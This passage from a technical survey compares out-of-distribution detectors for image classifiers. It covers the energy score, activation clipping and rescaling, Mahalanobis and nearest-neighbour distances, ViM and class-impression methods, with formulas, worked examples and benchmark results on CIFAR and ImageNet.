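Some methods are also slower during use. Rotation prediction has to process rotated copies of each input, and Zhang and colleagues found it among the methods that can take orders of magnitude longer than softmax confidence to score a batch of images. LogitNorm adds almost no scoring time.

### Which methods are expensive

LogitNorm adds almost no computation to a training run that is already planned, because dividing the logits by their length takes a negligible part of each step. But applying it to a finished ImageNet classifier requires at least a long fine-tuning run and a new round of tests.

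Training CSI takes a lot of compute in either case, because it multiplies the number of images in every epoch. The diffusion methods also take a lot of compute because they need many hours of image generation, as does NPOS when it trains a network from scratch for 500 epochs. VOS becomes compute-intensive when there are many classes and long feature vectors. Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning take little compute for small networks if suitable outliers are available, but they take days on one GPU for an ImageNet classifier.

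Chen and colleagues' complaint about the cost of training-based detectors is therefore too broad if it refers to hours or money, but it is more accurate as a comparison with training-free detectors. Even ten epochs of Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 take 60 times as many forward passes as collecting statistics from the same training images.

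## Scoring from the network's outputs and activations alone

The detectors that need the least computation score an input while the classifier processes it, which adds almost none to a prediction. They suit someone who has downloaded a trained classifier but has neither its training data nor the means to retrain it. Because they use so little information from the training set, they are also a test of Chen and colleagues' claim that training-free detectors make poor use of that data.

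### Softmax confidence, energy and the largest logit

Softmax confidence discards the overall height of the logits, and the energy score keeps it. The logits 2, 1 and 0 and the logits 102, 101 and 100, for example, give the same softmax probabilities but energy scores of 2.4 and 102.4. The largest logit, which is 2 in one case and 102 in the other, also works as a detection score. It is never far from the energy score:

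$$\max_i f_i(x) \;\le\; S_{\text{energy}}(x) \;\le\; \max_i f_i(x) + \log K$$

With 1,000 classes, $\log K$ is 6.9, and the gap is close to zero when one class is well ahead of the rest.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training raises the energy score of ID images. If the logits are again 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, a gradient step of size 1 on the cross-entropy loss raises the first logit by 0.335 and lowers the others by 0.245 and 0.090. The logits become 2.335, 0.755 and −0.090. Their average is still 1, but the energy score rises from 2.41 to 2.59. The network does not train on unknown images, but their energy scores may also rise if they resemble known ones.

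A uniform shift of the logits as large as from 2, 1 and 0 to 102, 101 and 100 is unlikely in practice, because it leaves the loss unchanged and so training does not push the network towards it. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) examined the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Among the feature directions that affect that layer's logits, the one that raises them all equally has the weakest effect.

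The choice of score probably matters more when several classes fit an image. ImageNet has many dog breeds, and a photograph of a dog might get a logit of 15 for two of them and 0 for the other 998 classes. Its softmax confidence is 50% and its energy score is 15.7. An unknown object with a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the rest has a softmax confidence of 75% and an energy score of 8.3. Only the energy score correctly ranks the dog above the unknown object.

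The energy score can improve one metric while worsening another. For the CIFAR-10 network of Liu and colleagues, it lowered FPR95 on house numbers from 48.5% to 35.6%, but it also lowered AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. Fewer house numbers passed the threshold, but those that did ranked higher among the CIFAR-10 images than before.

### ReAct: clipping large activations

Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so a single very large activation can make it high. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that OOD images often produce such activations. In a ResNet-50, the average activation was nearly the same for every unit on ImageNet images, but on OOD images it varied widely, and some units responded very strongly. ReAct limits their influence:

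1. Run ID images through the network and collect the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Set a limit $c$ at the 90th percentile of these activations. For the ResNet-50, $c$ was 1.00.
3. For each new input, replace every activation above the limit with the limit itself, $\bar h_j = \min(h_j, c)$.
4. Compute the logits from the clipped features and the energy score from the logits.

Suppose a logit is the sum of four features. An ID image has the features 0.9, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.6, and an OOD image has 0.2, 0.1, 3.5 and 0. Their logits are 3.4 and 3.8, so the OOD image looks more familiar. Clipping each feature at 1.0 changes the logits to 3.3 and 1.3.

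ReAct takes only one number from the ID data, a percentile of the activations. A thousand images give about two million activations in a ResNet-50, which is plenty for estimating it, so the user's own ID images should be enough.

The choice of percentile matters, however. Sun and colleagues chose it using images of random noise, which can be generated rather than collected. On their four ImageNet test sets, the average FPR95 was 58.4% without clipping, 44.6% with the limit at the 99th percentile, 31.4% at the 90th and 41.5% at the 80th. At the 65th percentile it was 74.6%, worse than without clipping. The benefit also depended on the test data. FPR95 fell from 55.7% to 20.4% on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, but only from 53.7% to 47.3% on textures.

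Clipping at the 90th percentile reduced classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. A system can avoid this loss by using the original features for classification and the clipped ones only for detection, which means computing the last layer twice.

### ASH and SCALE: removing and rescaling activations

ASH doesn't need even the one number that ReAct takes from ID data. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the activations of each input only with one another. The method sets all activations below the input's own $p$-th percentile to zero and then treats the remaining ones in one of three ways:

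- **ASH-P** leaves them unchanged.
- **ASH-B** gives them all the same value, chosen so that the sum of the activations stays as it was before pruning.
- **ASH-S** multiplies them by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the original activations divided by the sum of those that remain.

The best version of ASH-S on ImageNet removed 90% of the activations. Djurisic and colleagues offered no full explanation of why this works.

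In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the success to the rescaling. Their method, SCALE, computes the same factor $e^r$ but applies it to every activation and removes none. The factor is larger when an input's activations are spread evenly over many units, as they tend to be for ID images.

The following example shows the effect with ten activations, of which the pruning step keeps the largest two. Each activation has a weight of 1 in the logit.

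| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Original logit | 10 | 10 |
| $r$ | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| $e^r$ | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| Logit with pruning only (ASH-P) | 4 | 8 |
| Logit with pruning and rescaling (ASH-S) | 48.7 | 27.9 |
| Logit with rescaling only (SCALE) | 121.8 | 34.9 |

Pruning alone makes the OOD image appear more in-distribution than the ID image. Rescaling reverses this order, and the ratio between the two images' logits is largest when nothing is pruned.

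Xu and colleagues prove that $r$ is larger for ID images over some range of percentiles. They assume that activations follow a Gaussian distribution with negative values set to zero, and that the mean is larger relative to the spread for ID images. They support the Gaussian assumption with a statistical test that didn't reject it, which is weak evidence.

Results conflict on whether pruning activations improves detection. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more activations without rescaling, but Djurisic and colleagues found that removing 60% of them reduced FPR95 from 58.4% to 50.3%. Both sets of results suggest that rescaling matters more than pruning, since ASH-S, which does both, reached an FPR95 of 22.8% on the same test data.

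SCALE also leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged at 76.2%, because multiplying all of an input's features by one factor hardly affects the order of the classes. The order could change in rare cases because the constants $b$ in the last layer are not rescaled. The factor has to differ between inputs, since using the same factor for all of them would leave their ranking by largest logit essentially unchanged.

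ASH and SCALE need no training statistics, but both still require choosing a percentile. SCALE's AUROC rose up to the 85th percentile and then fell. Xu and colleagues confirmed the 85th-percentile setting on OOD validation data.

### Directions that change no logit

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet logits. A linear layer that turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000 must ignore at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space. If $z$ is one of them, then $W^\top z = 0$ and

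$$W^\top (h + \alpha z) + b = W^\top h + b$$

for any $\alpha$. Softmax confidence, the energy score and the largest logit therefore stay exactly the same however far the features move along $z$. Softmax confidence ignores at least one further direction, the one that raises all the logits equally.

Images with very different features can have the same logits. For example, suppose a network has three features and two logits, $f_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $f_2 = h_3$, and that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are nearly equal for every training image. A typical training image has the features 5, 5 and 1, which give the logits 10 and 1. An unknown image with the features 10, 0 and 1 is far from all the training images but has the same logits. Its features can't move any farther in that direction, because $h_2$ is already 0 and ReLU features can't be negative. The same restriction limits many such movements in a ResNet-50,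 but it wouldn't limit a movement in which no feature decreases.

In *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) add heavy noise to an image in directions that a layer ignores. The network's output doesn't change, although a person would immediately see that something is wrong.

Activation methods do respond to some of these movements. With a limit of 6, ReAct reduces the first logit of the unknown image from 10 to 6 and leaves the training image's logit at 10. But ReAct responds to the size of the activation and uses no information about where the training features lie. If the training images had the features 10, 0 and 1 and the unknown image had 5, 5 and 1, ReAct would lower the training images' scores instead.

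Zöngür and colleagues measured how much information the ignored directions contain. They kept only the part of each feature vector that doesn't affect the logits and compared it with the same part for a random 10% of the training images. This comparison reached an AUROC of 92.2% on far-OOD images, higher than the energy score's 89.5%, but only 66.4% on near-OOD images. The logits therefore leave out evidence that helps detect images plainly different from the training data. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) recovers some of this evidence by adding to the energy score a measure of how far an input's features lie from the directions that training features mainly occupy.

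### Results with almost no training data

On the older ImageNet tests, Chen and colleagues list an average FPR95 of 67.3% for softmax confidence, 58.4% for the energy score and 31.4% for ReAct, all with a ResNet-50. These tests use images from iNaturalist, textures and two collections of scenes, SUN and Places. Wang and colleagues point out in the ViM paper that many of the SUN and Places images are indistinguishable from ID images. Counting it as an error when a detector accepts those images probably makes the error rates too high for every detector.

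OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out SUN and Places. The table gives its ImageNet-1K results for a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues reported all the figures except those for SCALE, which Xu and colleagues measured under the same protocol.

| Detector | What it takes from ID data for scoring | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | nothing | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy score | nothing | 75.9% | 89.5% |
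| Largest logit | nothing | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| ReAct | one percentile | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | nothing | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| SCALE | nothing | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| Mahalanobis | class means and a covariance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | stored features | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | main directions of the features | 72.1% | 92.7% |

ASH uses no training data, yet it beat nearest neighbours by seven points on near-OOD images and almost six on far-OOD images. The Mahalanobis detector, which summarises every class, did much worse than softmax confidence. Chen and colleagues are right that many training-free detectors leave the training data unused, but those detectors performed best on this benchmark.

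The ranking doesn't hold everywhere. ASH did poorly on CIFAR-10, and both ASH and ReAct do much worse on transformer networks. The comparison with softmax confidence and the energy score may also slightly favor the activation methods, because Zhang and colleagues tuned detectors on images from OpenImage-O, one of the three far-OOD test sets, and those two scores had no settings to tune.

Training data can still improve the best of these scores. Zöngür and colleagues split each feature vector into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that affects them little or not at all. Applying SCALE only to the influential part raised near-OOD AUROC from 81.4% to 84.9%, but far-OOD AUROC fell from 96.5% to 93.6%. They then combined this score with a comparison between the other part and stored training features. The combination, ActSub, reached 84.2% and 97.0%. The stored features therefore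 helped mainly with far-OOD images, and the near-OOD gain came from a better use of the network's own weights. (Removing only the directions with no effect at all hardly changed SCALE's results.)

### TriScore: combining three signals

A detector that relies on one signal fails when an input leaves that signal unchanged. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, combine three signals from a finished classifier:

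- **Energy.** The detector subtracts each class's average logit over ID images and then computes the energy score. This corrects for classes whose logits are always high.
- **Distance to the decision boundary.** It measures the lead of the top logit over the average of the next four, and divides this by how quickly the lead changes as the late features change. A small result means that a slight change in the features could alter the prediction.
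- **Consistency.** It flips the image, crops it slightly and measures how much the class probabilities change.

Calibration uses at most 5,000 held-out ID images, and no OOD images, to compute the average logits and the normal range of each signal. TriScore converts each signal into standard deviations from its ID average, where higher values are more suspicious, and gives more weight to signals outside their normal range. Suppose one signal is 3.5 standard deviations above average, its normal range ends at 1.3, and the other two are at their averages. TriScore gives the first signal 95% of the weight, so the combined score is 3.3, compared with 1.2 for a plain average.

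The improvement concerns adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker in the main experiments knows the classifier but makes no attempt to fool the detector. Averaged over ten such attacks, TriScore had the highest AUROC on all four networks:

| Network | TriScore | Best of 15 other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.1% | 60.4% |
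| RegNet | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| Swin-T | 65.9% | 65.4% |

TriScore's lead is 0.5 to 1.7 points, and its results are still poor in absolute terms. To catch 95% of the altered images, it would have to flag 71% to 89% of the normal ones. It is also not robust against an attacker who targets both the network and the detector. The altered images still show known classes, so the test gives little evidence of how well TriScore detects unknown ones.

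On ordinary OOD images, TriScore's average AUROC over the four networks was 82.7%, and seven of the other detectors did better. TriScore also usually needs more computation than they do, with three forward passes and three partial backward passes per image. CADRef, which uses features of the training images, did best with 87.1%. Gursoy and Mansard think TriScore falls behind on such images because it lacks this information. But GEN, which uses only the network's outputs, came second with 86.2%, ahead of both ViM (85.4%) and nearest neighbours (83.5%).

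## Comparing new inputs with the training set

Some training-free detectors use far more information from the training set than a single percentile, so the complaint by Chen, Fu and colleagues is too broad if it means that such detectors ignore the training data. The complaint is harder to dismiss if it means that they use the data inefficiently, because several of the detectors that use more information do worse on ImageNet than softmax confidence.

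### Distance from the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis score. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$.
2. Subtract the mean of its class from each image's feature vector.
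3. Compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all these differences. It records how much each feature varies around the class means and which features vary together.
4. Score a new input by its distance from the nearest class mean, measured relative to this normal variation.

With $N$ training images $x_i$ of classes $y_i$, the formulas are

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h(x_i) - \mu_{y_i}\big)\big(h(x_i) - \mu_{y_i}\big)^\top$$

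$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \big(h(x) - \mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x) - \mu_c\big)$$

Suppose a network has two features that usually rise and fall together. The class means are (5, 5) and (15, 15), each feature has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9. For an input that differs from a class mean by $(a, b)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is $(a^2 + b^2 - 1.8ab)/0.19$.

| Features of the input | Straight-line distance from (5, 5) | Squared Mahalanobis distance from (5, 5) | Squared Mahalanobis distance from (15, 15) | Score |
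|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 67 | −4.2 |
| (6, 4) | 1.4 | 20 | 125 | −20 |
| (10, 0) | 7.1 | 500 | 605 | −500 |

The input (6, 4) is closer to a class mean in straight-line distance than (7, 7) is, but its Mahalanobis score is much lower because the two features rarely move in opposite directions in the training data. If the logits depend only on the sum of the two features, the energy score can't flag (6, 4) or (10, 0), but the Mahalanobis score can.

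The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance. Under this assumption, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians, but features with other distributions can also produce softmax probabilities. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the original classifier. This shows that the classes are well separated, but not that each is Gaussian.

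The first results were very good, partly because Lee and colleagues made two additions to the plain Mahalanobis score. One changes each input slightly in the direction that raises its score, as ODIN does. The other combines scores from several layers, with weights fitted on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, FPR95 was 67.5% with softmax confidence, 45.5% with the plain Mahalanobis score and 3.6% with both additions. However, the OOD images used for fitting came from the same dataset as the test images, and a practitioner would rarely have such images. When the researchers tuned on adversarially altered ID images instead, FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%, and from 8.1% to 58.1% for the corresponding CIFAR-100 network.

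### Subtracting the variation that says nothing about class

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over many directions in feature space, and most of them may be useless for detection. In a network with 2,048 features, if the Gaussian assumption holds, each direction adds 1 on average to the squared distance of a normal image, so the total averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. If an unknown image lies two standard deviations from normal in ten of the directions, its squared distance rises by about 40, which is less than one standard deviation of the total. If the score used only those ten directions, normal images would have a squared distance of about 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the extra 40 would be obvious.

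Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The two datasets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the rest they looked alike, but those directions made up much of the total. The relative Mahalanobis score therefore subtracts a second distance:

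$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c \big[ d_c(x) - d_0(x) \big]$$

Here $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from class $c$, and $d_0$ is the squared distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images without their labels. In a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel.

The correction raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% in this test, compared with 80.1% for softmax confidence. In a test with DNA sequences from unknown bacteria, it raised AUROC from 53.1% to 69.0%, compared with 66.5% for softmax confidence. In both tests, the relative score was slightly better than softmax confidence, although the plain score had been much worse. Ren and colleagues also made an artificial dataset in which known and unknown data differ in only one direction. On that dataset, the plain score reached 83.1% and the relative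 score 100%.

### Distance from the nearest training images

A class mean can lie where there are no training images. Suppose one feature is near 2 for photographs of perched birds and near 8 for birds in flight, and the class mean is 5. An input with the value 5 then gets the best possible Mahalanobis score for the bird class, although the nearest training image is about 3 units away.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assuming any shape. They scale every feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, and store the vectors of the training images. The score of a new input is its distance from the $k$-th nearest stored vector, with a minus sign:

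$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

The distance is also an estimate of how common such inputs are in the training data. If a ball of radius $r$ around the input contains $k$ of the $n$ stored vectors, the density there is roughly

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\, c\, r^{\,m-1}}$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $c$ is a constant. (The exponent is $m-1$ because vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere.) A larger distance means a lower density. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on this distance gives the same decisions as the best possible rule computed from the estimated density, if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID inputs are rare. Near-OOD inputs, which cluster close to the known classes, are unlikely to meet that condition.

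With an ordinary ResNet-50 and the older ImageNet tests, the average FPR95 was 54.7% for nearest neighbours, 58.4% for the energy score and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour detector accepted 11% of the texture images, 60% of the iNaturalist images and 78% of the Places scenes.

### ViM: adding the unexplained part of the features to the energy score

To compute the term that ViM adds to the energy score, Wang and colleagues first shift the feature vectors so that the constants $b$ in the last layer disappear. They then use 200,000 training images to find the $D$ directions that account for most of the size of the features, with $D = 1{,}000$ for networks with more than 1,500 features. The residual of a new input, $r(x)$, is the part of its feature vector that lies outside the space spanned by these directions.

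The method treats the length of the residual as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. Residuals and logits may have very different sizes, so a constant $\alpha$ puts them on the same scale. It equals the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual length. The detector uses the softmax probability of the extra class, which ranks inputs in the same order as

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$$

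If the average largest logit is 20 and the average residual length is 4, $\alpha$ is 5. Two inputs with an energy score of 18 and residuals of length 3 and 6 then score 3 and −12.

ViM helps most when unknown images have large residuals. On BiT, a variant of ResNet, texture images had an average residual of 8.2, and ViM's FPR95 was 4.7%. For iNaturalist images, the average residual was 4.7 and the FPR95 was 55.7%. ReAct and a score based on softmax probabilities both did better than ViM on the iNaturalist images.

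### Gram matrices: checking which channels are active together

Each channel of a convolutional layer records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. The layer's Gram matrix contains one number for each pair of channels, and this number is large if both channels are active in the same places. In 2020, Sastry and Oore used these numbers to detect OOD inputs. For each class, layer and pair of channels, their method stores the smallest and largest values among the training images. It then compares a new input's values with the ranges for its predicted class and adds up how far they fall outside those ranges.

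For example, suppose one channel has the activations 1, 0, 2 and 3 at four places in an image and another has 1, 0, 1 and 2. The products add up to $1 + 0 + 2 + 6 = 9$. If this sum ranges from 2 to 6 across the training images of the predicted class, 9 exceeds the upper limit by 3, or half of that limit, so this pair adds 0.5 to the deviation. The full method repeats the calculation with powers of the activations, which give more weight to the strongest ones.

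### Results on the common benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested all of these detectors on the same networks. The table shows AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 80.3% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 58.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4% | 46.3% | 49.7% | 67.5% |
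| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 80.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 75.0% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| Gram matrices | 58.7% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 79.7% |

On near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, only the relative Mahalanobis score beat softmax confidence, by one point. The detectors that use the most detailed information, taken from several layers, were among the worst. On far-OOD images, nearest neighbours and ViM clearly beat softmax confidence, so the training data contained useful information about inputs that differ plainly from it.

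The ranking depends on the network. Wang and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on ResNet-50d, a variant of the ResNet-50 in the table, and found an average AUROC of 88.3%, compared with 78.0% for softmax confidence. They also used different OOD data, including ImageNet-O as one of four test sets, and its misleading images put softmax confidence at a disadvantage.

### Why the training data are hard to use

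The classes don't share one Gaussian shape. Sun and colleagues applied a standard statistical test to their feature vectors, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption for each class. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that extreme values were much more common than a Gaussian allows in several ImageNet networks, and that the spread differed between classes. A shared covariance therefore makes distances too small for compact classes and too large for varied ones. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 in a compact class and 9 in a varied class of the same size, so the shared variance is 5. An input three units from the compact class's mean is three standard deviations away, yet its squared distance is only $9/5 = 1.8$. An ordinary image of the varied class, five units from its mean, gets $25/5 = 5$, so the detector would flag it first.

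Giving each class its own covariance matrix would need far more data. A symmetric matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class. With fewer images than features, the matrix has no inverse, so the formula can't be used unmodified. The shared matrix has an inverse if no direction is constant, but inverting it magnifies the directions with the least variation. If the true variance in a direction is 0.0002 and rounding or sampling error makes it 0.0001, that direction counts twice as much as it should. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the inverse as potentially "numerically unstable". *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on self-supervised detection, mentions a similar difficulty for the relative score in high dimensions.

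On ImageNet, sampling error is probably the smaller problem, since 1.28 million images are enough to estimate a shared variance to within about 0.1% if the data are roughly Gaussian. It matters more for a hospital with 1,500 scans, which are too few to invert even the shared covariance matrix. The usual remedies are to add a small constant to every variance or to reduce the number of features first. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) uses a more elaborate remedy, adjusting the covariance dynamically instead of fixing it in advance. On four near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 68.8% to 79.8%.

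Differences in the length of feature vectors also distort distances. For example, the vector (3, 4) is 5 units from (6, 8), which points in the same direction, but only 1.4 units from (4, 3), which points in a different one. In one of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, a Swin transformer, inputs with short feature vectors got scores typical of ID inputs whether or not they were ID. This explains why the Mahalanobis score sometimes accepts plain black or single-coloured images, which activate the network weakly and so have short feature vectors.

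Whether ID or OOD images have longer feature vectors depends on the network. Sun and colleagues found that ID images had longer vectors, which made the distances between ID images large. The FPR95 of their nearest-neighbour detector was 61 points higher without scaling the vectors to length one. Müller and Hein show that ID images don't always have longer vectors.

The last difficulty is that the network is trained to tell the known classes apart, so its features may leave out details that would reveal an unknown one. If a known and an unknown image have the same feature vector, no comparison with the training features can separate them. The clearest evidence that the features matter comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained a second ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. With the same training images and the same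 nearest-neighbour score, FPR95 fell from 54.7% to 38.5%. But this network needed 700 epochs of training, so the improved detector is no longer training-free.

It is harder to show that longer training destroys useful information. In the DNA experiment by Ren and colleagues, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 66.2% to 53.1% between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, while classification accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. But the relative Mahalanobis score improved over the same period, so much of the information must still have been in the features, even though the plain score did not capture it.

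Earlier layers retain more detail about the image, and Lee and colleagues found that they often gave better scores on small images. They don't seem to help on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 49.7% with several layers, and when Wang and colleagues added earlier layers for BiT, the average fell from 86.6% to 56%.

### Normalising the feature length

Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, adds one step: dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the score of a new input. The nearest-neighbour detector already did this, but the Mahalanobis score had mostly been computed from unscaled features, except when the network itself was trained with normalised ones.

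Normalising the features brings them closer to what the score assumes. Müller and Hein measured how much the variances of individual classes differ from the shared variance, where 0 means no difference. For the Swin transformer, normalising reduced this figure from 0.26 to 0.12. False alarms also became more evenly spread across classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the wrongly flagged images came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before normalising and from 728 afterwards.

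They tested 44 ImageNet networks on the five OOD datasets that Zhang and colleagues use, two near-OOD and three far-OOD. The table shows the average FPR95.

| Detector | Without normalising | With normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 41.9% | – |
| Nearest neighbours | – | 48.9% |
| Energy score | 53.0% | – |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | – |

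Mahalanobis++ was the best method for 30 of the 44 networks and improved on the plain score for 41. For one network, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Normalising also fixed the plain score's failures on artificial images. A method failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images. On three networks, the plain score failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests, while Mahalanobis++ passed them all.

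Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths already fit the Gaussian assumption. The third was a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, for which FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0% with normalising. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues uses a different version of ResNet-50, on which the plain score does much worse, so neither figure can be used to estimate how much normalising would help there.

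The hardest near-OOD images remain a problem. On SSB-hard, a set of ImageNet-like photographs from other classes, normalising reduced the Swin transformer's FPR95 from 81.4% to 62.0%, but the energy score's FPR95 was 47.8% without any training statistics. On NINCO, a smaller near-OOD set from which its creators removed images of known classes, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR95 of 31.3%, compared with 38.3% for the energy score. A simple correction can therefore make the training data much more useful, but not the best source for detecting every kind of unknown image.

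### Storage, speed and privacy

A nearest-neighbour detector for ImageNet has to store 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each. At four bytes per number, that is about 10.5 GB, roughly 100 times the size of the ResNet-50. The other detectors need much less storage.

| Detector | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | all training vectors | 10.5 GB |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% sample | 12,800 training vectors | 105 MB |
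| Mahalanobis | 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix | 25 MB |
| ViM | 1,000 directions | 8 MB |

Most of the 10.5 GB is unnecessary. Sun and colleagues found an FPR95 of 54.3% with a random 1% of the training images and 54.7% with all of them. For the smaller sample they reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, so the detector still measured the distance within which 0.1% of the stored vectors lie. Practitioners can therefore store much less data, but the result also gives some support to the complaint that training-free detectors make poor use of the training data, since the other 99% of the images did not improve detection.

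Scoring an image took 7.0 milliseconds with softmax confidence, 10.3 with nearest neighbours and the full training set, 7.0 with nearest neighbours and the 1% sample, and 35.8 with the Mahalanobis score. A simple program for the Mahalanobis score multiplies by the inverse covariance matrix separately for each of the 1,000 classes, which takes about as many operations as running the network. Factoring the matrix as $\Sigma^{-1} = A^\top A$ avoids much of this work, because the squared distance then equals $\lVert A h(x) - A \mu_c \rVert^2$. The program can compute every $A\mu_c$ in advance and then needs only one large matrix multiplication per input.

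Stored features may also reveal private data. Each vector comes from one image, such as one patient's scan. With $k = 1$, a scan from the training set has a distance of zero, so anyone with a copy of the scan and access to the detector's scores can tell whether the patient was in the training set. A large $k$ mostly hides this from people who see only the scores, but not from someone who obtains the stored vectors. Class means are safer because they average many images, but if a rare disease has only two patients, its mean gives them little anonymity.

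Someone without access to the training set can often use other ID images instead. The 1% sample contained about 13 images per class, so a small collection may be enough for a nearest-neighbour detector if it covers every known class. Images that the network was not trained on may represent future normal inputs better, because a network can fit its training images more closely than new ones.

### Rebuilding training data from the weights

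If there are no ID images either, a trained network still contains traces of its training data. Batch normalisation layers store the average and variance of each channel's activations during training. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing*, use these numbers to create substitute images. Their method, C2IR, has three steps:

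1. Start with random noise and choose a class, such as "bird".
2. Change the pixels gradually so that the network becomes more confident in that class, and so that the activations in each layer match the stored averages and variances.
3. Repeat this for many images of each class, and record their average activations.

If $\mu_l(\hat x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat x)$ are the mean and variance of the activations of image $\hat x$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ and $v_l$ are the stored values, the second step minimises

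$$-\log p_c(\hat x) + \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat x) - m_l \rVert + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat x) - v_l \rVert$$

The detector compares a new input's activations in each layer with the average for its predicted class. It gives more weight to layers whose activations more strongly affected the class score while the images were being generated.

The researchers created 2,500 images for each CIFAR-10 class and tested a ResNet-34. On house numbers, C2IR had an FPR95 of 5.5%, compared with 22.4% for the energy score. On CIFAR-100, which is near-OOD, C2IR had 41.1% and the energy score 49.9%. Over seven test sets, C2IR averaged 13.9% and the energy score 28.8%, but those averages include resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues exclude both from their benchmark because visible artefacts make the resized images trivially easy to detect.

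The substitute images don't work equally well with every detector. Gram matrices computed from them reached an average AUROC of 87.1% on three test sets, while C2IR reached 98.9%. C2IR also needs batch normalisation layers, which most vision transformers lack, and the evidence covers only CIFAR-10. At the same rate, ImageNet would require 2.5 million generated images. C2IR also shows that deleting the training images and their features doesn't remove every trace of them, which matters for privacy. The rebuilt images show recognisable traits of a class, which reveals much less than recovering a particular person's picture would.

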